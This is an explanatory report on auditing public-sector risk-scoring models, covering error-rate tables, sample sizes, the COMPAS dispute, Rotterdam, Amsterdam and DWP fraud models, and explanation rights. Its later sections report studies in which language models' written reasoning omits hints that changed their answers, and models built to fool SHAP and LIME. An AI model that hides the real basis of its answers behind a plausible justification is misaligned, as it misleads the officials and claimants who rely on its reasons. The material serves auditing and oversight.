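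However, a cleared reviewer can't replace the person affected. The benefits office learned that its wage register was out of date when a claimant sent payslips. People can't correct a secret file this way because they can't see it. The reviewer may see that an officer followed every rule and still not know that the central fact is wrong. Telling people later helps a little. Dutch law requires the services to consider whether they can inform the person five years after certain kinds of surveillance end. By then, the person may have lost a job or a visa without knowing why.

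Cleared reviewers also see only what the services recorded. When the CTIVD investigated suspected leaks at the national counterterrorism office, it found that the AIVD had passed on personal data orally and had documented this only four years later. A wider choice of reviewers would not have solved that problem, but it would help with checking secret audits, which outsiders can't repeat. A second cleared team, from the audit office or a court, could redo a sample of the first team's work.

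Secrecy is much harder to justify for counts, such as how many high-impact systems a service runs, how many waivers are in force or how many approvals a supervisor refused. The Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had needed senior review. An adversary could do very little with a newer figure, but Congress and the public could use it to tell whether the review has ever taken place.

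## Testing outcomes for error and discrimination

A benefits office usually learns within weeks whether a claim flagged by a model was correct, because its investigators ask the claimant for payslips and bank statements and then decide. If the office also checks some of the claims the model did not flag, an auditor can use the outcomes to count the model's errors and compare them between groups. A supervisor of a secret service, by contrast, can seldom find out whether the people a model flagged were innocent.

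### Error rates at the benefits office

In 2025 the invented office's model scored 80,000 claims from people born in the country (group A) and 20,000 from people born abroad (group B). Suppose 2% of the claims in each group are irregular, meaning they contain an error or false statement that affects the payment.

| Claims | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular and flagged | 800 | 240 | 1,040 |
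| Correct but flagged | 400 | 560 | 960 |
| Irregular but not flagged | 800 | 160 | 960 |
| Correct and not flagged | 78,000 | 19,040 | 97,040 |

An auditor can calculate four common measures from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claims the model got right ÷ all claims | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| Precision | Irregular flagged claims ÷ all flagged claims | 67% | 30% |
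| False positive rate | Correct claims flagged ÷ all correct claims | 0.51% | 2.86% |
| False negative rate | Irregular claims missed ÷ all irregular claims | 50% | 40% |

Accuracy is close to useless here because the model's overall 98.08% is barely higher than the 98% that a program would score by never flagging anyone. Precision measures how well the office uses its investigators' time, and in group B, seven out of ten investigations are of claimants who did nothing wrong.

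The false positive rate matters most for honest claimants, and those born abroad (group B) are 5.6 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those born in the country (group A). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.9 to 6.4, and the office's own fairness policy allows a ratio of only 1.2, so an auditor would find that the results contradict the office's claim to meet its policy. The model does catch a larger share of the irregular claims in group B, which an official might cite in its defence, but only by flagging 4% of that group, compared with 1.5% of group A.

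### Checking claims the model did not flag

The office's ordinary records contain only the first two rows of counts. If nobody checks unflagged claims, the 960 irregular claims the model missed go unrecorded, and the office could believe that there were 1,040 irregular claims last year and its model caught them all. The next version of the model would then be trained on claims that the old version flagged.

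The missing rows affect some measures much more than others. Suppose the true share of irregular claims in group B were 6% instead of 2%. Precision would stay at 30%, since investigators have checked every flagged claim, and the false positive rate would rise only from 2.86% to 2.98%. But the false negative rate would double to 80%. The office could also argue that it flags more people born abroad because more of their claims are irregular. An auditor can't judge that argument without knowing the true share of irregular claims in each group.

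To estimate what share of irregular claims the model misses, investigators have to check a random sample of unflagged claims. If they checked 2,000 from group A, they would expect to find about 20 irregular ones. Finding exactly 20 would put the group's false negative rate between 38% and 60%, which is a wide range but far better than no estimate. The investigators shouldn't know whether a claim was flagged by the model or drawn at random, because people may search harder when they expect to find something.

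Random checks burden claimants whom the office has no particular reason to doubt, and about 99 in 100 of them are honest. The office can reduce this burden by paying them as usual during the check and starting with records it already holds. Britain's welfare department, the DWP, already samples claims on a large scale to estimate fraud and error. According to the UK National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026), this sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26. For benefits it has never measured, the department assumes a rate, typically one from a similar benefit.

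### How many files to check

Suppose an auditor wants to have a second investigator redo a sample of decisions in both groups, and suspects that 6% are wrong in one group and 4% in the other. The number of files needed from each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if the groups did not differ at all, the auditor would wrongly report a difference in 5% of such audits. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power: if the rates really are 6% and 4%, the auditor would detect the difference in four audits out of five.

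With these rates, the square bracket is 0.0564 + 0.0384 = 0.0948 and the squared difference is 0.0004. The result is 7.84 × 0.0948 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,860 files per group. At an hour per file, reviewing both samples would take one person more than two years. Distinguishing 6% from 5% would take about 8,150 files per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

The auditor should draw the two samples separately. Only a fifth of the office's claims come from group B, so a single draw from all claims would need 9,300 files to yield 1,860 from that group.

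Small samples tend to favour the agency. With 300 files per group, the auditor would miss a real difference between 6% and 4% about four times out of five, and the agency could then announce that an audit had found "no significant difference". Any report that uses this phrase should also give the sample size and the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected. Even the larger sample is suitable only for common errors, and very rare failures need other methods.

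### The COMPAS dispute

An auditor with good data still has to decide which measure should be equal between groups. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, the program whose score a judge mentioned when sentencing Eric Loomis. The news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS predictions with later reoffending. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues recount in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as black ones to have been labelled low-risk. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, defended the program by saying that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants, a property called calibration.

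Both sides can be right. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people with a high-risk label reoffend and 20% of those with a low-risk label do. The labels then mean exactly the same thing in both groups. But half of the first group reoffends, and only 30% of the second:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled high-risk | 750, of whom 450 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
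| Labelled low-risk | 250, of whom 50 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| False positive rate | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% | 100 ÷ 700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 50 ÷ 500 = 10% | 150 ÷ 300 = 50% |

If the labels are to mean the same in both groups, the group with more reoffenders must have more people labelled high-risk. Since 40% of the people with that label never reoffend, the same group also has more people wrongly labelled. The general relation, with p for the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), is

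false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the program's high-risk labels are never wrong.

Northpointe's standard suits a judge who wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while ProPublica's suits a defendant who would not have reoffended and wants the same protection as anyone else from being wrongly labeled high risk. A court system could equalize false positive rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which may be unlawful. The base rates are also disputable, because official figures on reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest. Data scientists can explain what each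 option would do, but legislators and courts should decide which standard applies, because the choice determines who is harmed by the errors.

The benefits office can't use this excuse if its two groups have the same base rate, 2%, because a model could mathematically have equal precision and equal error rates in both. The office's model does worse for honest people in group B on both measures. An auditor can rule out the excuse only after random checks have established that the base rates are the same.

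### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, combined 500 small decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. In an average year the city investigated the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to send documents, while others received home visits.

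Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, spent almost two years obtaining the material for its 2023 analysis of Rotterdam's model. The city handed over the source code and eventually the model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but accidentally included the data in charts it sent. The journalists never received the outcomes, so they could measure who got high scores but not how often the model was wrong about each group.

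The journalists tested each input in two ways. They first compared the real scores of groups such as parents and non-parents. They then made copies of the whole dataset, changed only that input and scored everyone again. Parents appeared in the high-risk tenth 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data. When the journalists gave everyone one child and left the other inputs unchanged, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things that parents have in common. Changing only sex made women 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch, and a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a profile of a single Dutch man.

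Copying people in this way can produce implausible combinations, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler. Braun and colleagues repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results. They acknowledge the more basic limit that unequal flag rates alone don't show that a model is wrong about anyone, since groups may differ in how often they break the rules.

In Rotterdam's random checks, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, compared with about half of the people in the model's training data. That data combined random checks with tips, themed investigations and the model's own selections. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If that refers to violations found per investigation, about 32 of every 100 people the model selected had broken a rule, and 68 had not. Age was the model's most important input, and being young raised a person's score,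 but the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880.

The code for Rotterdam's model contained a script to check whether the model flagged certain groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the script. According to an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that residents could not find out whether the model had flagged them. The city accepted the journalists' overall findings, said it had reached similar conclusions, and conceded that such a model could never be entirely free of bias. It planned a simpler replacement but declined to share details.

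### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, assessed new welfare applications using only 15 inputs, which did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background. The modelling technique let people see how much each input added to the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and reject a higher share of those it investigated.

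Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists tested the city's model. Data protection law barred the city from giving them individual records, so they sent their tests to the city. City staff ran the tests on the real data and returned counts of right and wrong flags for groups defined by sex, age, nationality and parenthood. The journalists had to trust these numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results. Still, they got the kind of outcome data that Rotterdam had withheld, and an auditor who is not allowed to hold personal data could use the same arrangement.

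For the first version of the model, the counts gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Dutch nationals fared worse on the second measure, and other applicants fared worse on the other three. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others worth investigating. Because these base rates differed, the four measures could not all be equal across the two groups.

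Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. But this measure divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people who did make mistakes, so the result looks better for any group with many irregular applications. The ratio between the two columns is 1.3 to 1 on the city's measure but 1.7 to 1 on the false positive rate, which divides wrong flags only by the number of people with nothing to correct.

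To remove the gap, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. Among applications not worth investigating, it did the reverse. In tests on past applications, the nationality gap almost vanished, but the gap for full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to protect, widened. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, believed that promising early results had vindicated the approach, according to an account republished by the Pulitzer Center.

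The pilot ran from June to August 2023 on all incoming applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem hardly changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating while the old manual process had flagged only about 7% of recipients. Raising the threshold would have reduced flags, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

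Chance may account for some of it. If 14% of men are wrongly flagged, reliably detecting a 22% difference requires about 2,200 applicants of each sex, based on the sample-size formula, and one city may not get that many in three months. The city shelved the pilot in November 2023 and the whole project in the autumn of 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias under one definition always increases it under another. This overstates the mathematical result, which only rules out equality on every measure at once when base rates differ between groups. A model that predicts better can improve on several measures together. Smart Check predicted no better than the caseworkers it replaced, so the city had little to gain by keeping it.

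### The British analyses of benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to flag advance requests that may be fraudulent. Officials then approve or refuse each flagged request. They also review a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, and they aren't shown risk scores or told which requests the model flagged.

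In February 2024 the department analysed the model for bias. It found statistically significant differences for every characteristic it tested, including age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department promised to publish its bias analyses, according to the charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

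DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model refers them to an official and how often the official then refuses the advance. The department counts a refusal as a correct referral. It calls a ratio "notable" if it falls below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Compared with | Referrals | Correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
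| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | Others | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department considers it a good sign when both ratios move in the same direction, as they do for the youngest group, because the model's referrals then seem to reflect real differences in fraud. For people aged 55 to 65, the ratios clearly move in opposite directions. The model refers them almost three times as often, but officials confirm the suspected fraud much less often.

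The department's two measures leave out the false positive rate, which makes the result for non-UK nationals look milder than it is. Officials refuse about the same share of referred requests in both groups, but the model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. So for every 1,000 requests, at least 2.27 times as many non-UK nationals go through a check that ends in approval, though the median delay in such cases was only one day. The analysis also counts an official's wrongful refusal of an honest applicant as a success for the model.

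The department also reports that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as a random sample, which combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". The 2.9 figure can be right only if the department sampled the same fraction of each kind or weighted the results. If half of the sample were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half the rate among high-risk requests, and the ratio could not exceed two. The random sample is also meant to monitor false negatives, but the assessment doesn't include a false negative rate.

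The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. In December 2025 its most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He also said that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. Trendall (2026) notes in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the refusals amount to less than 0.2% of all advances. The department didn't tell Trendall whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model.

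In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into whether the model disadvantaged them. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), classified information from the department satisfied it that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". The absence of nationality as an input is weak evidence about outcomes. Smart Check didn't use nationality either, and its first version still wrongly flagged foreign nationals more often, because other inputs can correlate with nationality. The ratio of 2.27 therefore needs an explanation even if nationality isn't an input.

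In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, and for the referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The department answered that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that by November the department was testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff make all the decisions. This model could affect people's regular income, so random checks and published error rates would matter more than they do for advances.

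### When nobody has recorded the characteristic

Age was the only legally protected characteristic that the British department could test in 2025. It asks claimants about ethnicity and other characteristics, but answering is optional, and it analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond. Too few of the people the model rated high-risk had answered. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

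The 70% rule itself is sensible. Suppose the benefits office flagged 4% of claimants born abroad and 1.5% of everyone else, but had no register of birthplaces and relied on an optional question. If 30% of flagged claimants born abroad answered and 80% of all other claimants did, the office would calculate rates of 1.54% and 1.50%, and the gap would almost disappear. The response rate for all claimants would look adequate, at about 80%. The British rule would still stop the office from using these data, because only 60% of flagged claimants answered.

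Privacy law creates a second obstacle. European data protection rules treat ethnic origin and health, which includes disability, as special categories that organisations may process only on specific grounds. Age, sex and nationality don't have this protection, which is one reason audits often cover them but not ethnicity. Auditors sometimes use a substitute, as the journalists did with language in Rotterdam, but many people with poor Dutch have no migrant background and many migrants speak Dutch well.

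The AI Act originally let only suppliers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The amendment of July 2026 extended this legal basis to AI models and systems more widely, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should make it easier for agencies to lawfully test the models they use. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must consider non-sensitive or artificial data first, replace names with codes, control access, limit sharing and delete the data in good time.

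Orrick also points out that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. It also doesn't supply data that nobody has collected. If the national statistics office holds data on ethnic background, and national law allows the link, the benefits office could send the statisticians a coded list of claims with each score and outcome. They would match the two datasets and return only the counts for each group, much as Amsterdam did for the journalists. They would probably have to suppress the counts for very small groups to protect individuals, so the auditor would learn least about the smallest minorities.

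## Explaining a single decision and checking the official's part

Error rates for groups are of little use to a person who appeals. The woman with three short jobs needs a reason she can dispute. If the office tells her the wage register lists only two of her jobs, she can send the missing payslip, but she has no way to answer "your claim was high-risk". Her March 2025 letter didn't mention a score. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often don't know AI is affecting their rights.

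### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A benefits office would normally need such a law. The safeguards must at least let claimants ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

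In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied this rule to credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If it weren't, nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

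Suppose the benefits office's investigators held the payment on 1,960 of the 2,000 flagged claims and closed the other 40 without contacting the claimant. A claimant could argue from the SCHUFA judgment that the score decided the matter. The office could answer that SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and that its own investigators look at every file. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, explain that on a widespread reading Article 22 did not apply if a person with the training and authority to depart from the program's suggestion genuinely checked each case. The office's defence is therefore a factual claim about its investigators, which an auditor can test.

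In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The credit company told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it disclosed suggested her credit was very good. The court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the company had used her data to reach the result. The company can't meet this duty by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

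The benefits office could write to the claimant: "Your declared jobs did not match the wage register. If the register had listed all three jobs, your score would have been 0.64 instead of 0.871, and we would not have flagged your claim." It can write this only if it kept the input and the model. An auditor should also check how the office chooses which change to report, since many changes would lower a score. Telling her that her score would have been lower if she had had only one job might be equally true, but it would give her nothing to correct.

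The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests case by case. The customer may still be unable to verify the explanation herself. A court-appointed expert had proposed giving her a year of other people's scores for comparison, but under the ruling those scores must also go to the regulator or court first.

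Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a second right, to ask the agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III, even when the decision isn't fully automated. Wendehorst and Dorffner read it as covering, in principle, any use that could substantially influence the outcome, including when an official makes the decision. They add that an agency can't escape the duty by arguing that it used a high-risk system only for a minor task. Wendehorst had earlier proposed rights of this kind to the same ministry.

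Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR right to an explanation takes precedence where the two overlap. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations to give a person enough information to recognise a breach of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight, and then complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 86 sets no deadline, but BEUC wants agencies that refuse an explanation to give reasons within a short one.

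Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk classification it depends on (Holistic AI, *Article 113*). Until December 2027, claimants will probably have to rely on the GDPR. The GDPR may change too, as the EU's member states agreed their position on simplifying data protection law in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

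### A score simple enough to read

An office can obtain reasons most directly from a model that people can calculate by hand. Suppose the benefits office replaced its 22-input model with five lines of points and flagged every claim with six points or more:

| Line | Points | Her claim on 4 March | With the corrected register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared jobs don't match the wage register | 3 | 3 | 0 |
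| Three or more jobs in the past year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Declared income differs from the register by more than 10% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Office corrected an earlier claim within three years | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Same employer for at least a year | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 2 |

The woman can check the sum in a minute and see that five of her seven points come from a register that was out of date. She can also ask why having three jobs should count against anyone. The office can still base the points on past cases, using software to find the small whole numbers that best separate irregular claims from correct ones.

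A readable score can still be unfair, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check.

### Attribution after the fact

If the model is too complicated to read, the office can use separate software to estimate how much each input contributed to a score. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The software starts from the average score of all claims, reveals the claimant's data one input at a time and records how much the score moves at each step. The movement depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. For input i out of n inputs, the contribution is

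φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known.

Suppose for simplicity that only two facts matter: the mismatch with the register and the three short jobs. The score is 0.10 on average, 0.30 if only the mismatch is known, 0.65 if only the short jobs are known, and 0.871 if both are known. Each fact's contribution is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds when the other fact is already known. This is (0.20 + 0.221) ÷ 2 = 0.21 for the mismatch and (0.55 + 0.571) ÷ 2 = 0.56 for the short jobs. Together, the two contributions add up to the difference between the average score and hers.

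This answer is correct but could mislead her. Her short jobs contributed more, but the record of them is accurate and she can't change it. The mismatch contributed less, but it is an error, and correcting it would have put her below the 0.83 threshold. To contest the decision, she needs the attribution less than the statement the CJEU described, which would tell her whether different data would have changed the result.

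A dishonest supplier can also design a model to mislead these methods. To estimate a score with some inputs unknown, the software fills the gaps with values from other records, which produces many artificial people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell such artificial records from real ones. They then built a model that judged real people by race alone, or by sex in a set of German credit data, and judged artificial records by an irrelevant feature. SHAP and LIME, a similar method, usually ranked the irrelevant feature first, although the model had ignored it for every real person the detector classified as real.

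The experiment shows how a supplier could cheat deliberately, but it does not estimate how often suppliers do. An auditor can protect against this by counting real outcomes for each group, because a model disguised in this way still discriminates against real people.

### A language model's own reasons

Many current language models write out their reasoning in fluent prose before they answer, and an official may take this text for a record of how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for trusting the text: the written reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it must change the answer. The last condition fails if the model answers directly from the prompt and writes a plausible justification alongside.

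Researchers test the second condition by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

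*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

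A model's final answer may be less informative than the reasoning behind it. In Young's experiment, a keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) investigates this gap further. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, but a keyword count can't establish this, since final answers may contain fewer of the keywords because they are shorter. The gap still matters to an agency that rents a model and receives only the final answer.

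Agencies can now rent much newer models than these, so an auditor should test the one in use. At the benefits office, the auditor could take 500 old files and ask the model for a recommendation on each, with and without an added remark from a colleague that the claimant "seems dishonest". If the remark changes 60 recommendations and the written reasons mention it in 24 of them, the reasons left out a decisive influence in 60% of those cases. The auditor should also run some files twice unchanged, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

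Written reasoning is still useful for finding faults. If a model writes that a claimant's foreign surname is suspicious, the auditor has a strong lead, but reasoning that never mentions surnames is very weak evidence that the surname had no effect on the decision.

### Rudin's argument and the loss of accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that a simplified explanation can't match a complicated model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of claimants is wrong about the other 10%, and a claimant can't tell which group she is in. Rudin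 also notes that data errors are hard to notice in a secret model with many inputs.

Critics object that simple models are less accurate than complicated ones, which is clearly true for photographs, speech and free text, where no points score comes close. For tables of meaningful facts, such as ages, incomes and numbers of jobs, simple models often lose little or no accuracy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS, the commercial program from the Loomis case, correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend about 65% of the time. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.

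Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, their readable model rated the patient who died as higher risk 86% of the time, against 85% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Because doctors could read the model, they saw that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma patients in the data had survived more often because hospitals gave them intensive care. A model with this fault could have led hospitals to send asthma patients home, and good overall accuracy would have hidden the fault.

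These are selected examples, and a readable model will do worse on some tasks. An office can check how one does on its own task by building both kinds of model. Suppose the present model flags 2,000 claims a year and 52% are irregular, while a points score flags the same number and 50% are irregular. With the points score, the office would investigate 40 more honest people each year, but all 2,000 could see why they were flagged. I would usually accept that trade-off for a fraud check, but an office should show the figures to whoever is responsible for the policy. An auditor can ask the supplier for this comparison, and a supplier that has never tried a simple model can't claim that accuracy requires a complicated one.

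### Automation bias

Agencies often answer doubts about a model by saying that an official makes the decision. That official may show automation bias, the tendency to rely on a program's advice without looking hard enough for evidence against it. The official may act on a wrong flag, or overlook an obvious problem because the program didn't flag it. Experiments on this bias in public officials have produced mixed results.

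Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical decision with the help of a prediction that they were told came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and this was also true of the 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not, perhaps because they were tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The comparison does not show whether people check either kind of advice enough.

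Friso Selten and colleagues (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their own first judgement, and adding an explanation did not increase their trust. An officer who reviews a model's recommendations is therefore likely to approve those that reflect a prejudice they share.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to a child welfare hotline to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. These staff could hear the caller's account and consult other records, whereas the benefits office's investigators had only the outdated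 register to check against when they held the woman's payment.

The effect can be very large when the advice looks authoritative. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group dropped from 82% to 46%. These results may not carry over to benefits investigators, but an auditor can copy the study's design to test them.

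### Testing the review

Auditors often begin with the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject. At the benefits office it is 2%, since investigators closed 40 of 2,000 flagged cases without acting. On its own this figure proves nothing. Two hypothetical teams can have the same rate:

| | Careful team, accurate model | Careless team, poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Flags reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
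| Wrong flags | 20 | 480 |
| Flags overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong flags overridden | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong flags that officials accepted | 0 | 470 |

The careless team overrides flags at random, so only about half of its overrides are right. An auditor can tell the two teams apart only by finding out which flags were wrong. A high override rate would not show that officials use their judgment well either. In Kentucky, Alex Albright (2019) found that judges overrode recommendations for release without cash bail more often for black defendants than for similar white ones.

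Time per file is a second clue. The investigator held the woman's payment seven minutes after opening her file, which is enough time to read a short one. If half of all holds came within 20 seconds of opening the file, the investigators could not have read the documents in those cases. The auditor can set a benchmark by timing a few experienced investigators as they carefully review a sample of files. A long time is weaker evidence, because a file can stay open while the investigator does something else. The auditor should also count the steps on the screen. The software discourages disagreement if accepting a flag takes one click but rejecting it means writing a paragraph and asking a supervisor.

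The auditor can test whether investigators check the model's recommendations by planting wrong ones. The office takes 100 old claims that it knows to be correct, marks them "high risk" and mixes copies into the investigators' normal work, while making sure that no real payment is stopped. If investigators clear 35 of them, the true rate at which they catch wrong flags is probably between 26% and 45%. Each file must contain the evidence that clears the claimant, since otherwise investigators could only guess. Other planted files should contain an obvious error but no flag, to test whether investigators notice what the model missed. Staff should know that the office runs these tests but not which files are planted, because people who recognise a test may work more carefully.

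The most informative check compares officials who see the score with officials who don't. The auditor assigns flagged files at random to two groups of investigators and hides the label from one. Suppose that among 1,000 flagged claims, 480 are correct and 520 irregular, as at the benefits office, and the investigators act as follows:

| | Label shown | Label hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims held | 90%, or 432 | 30%, or 144 |
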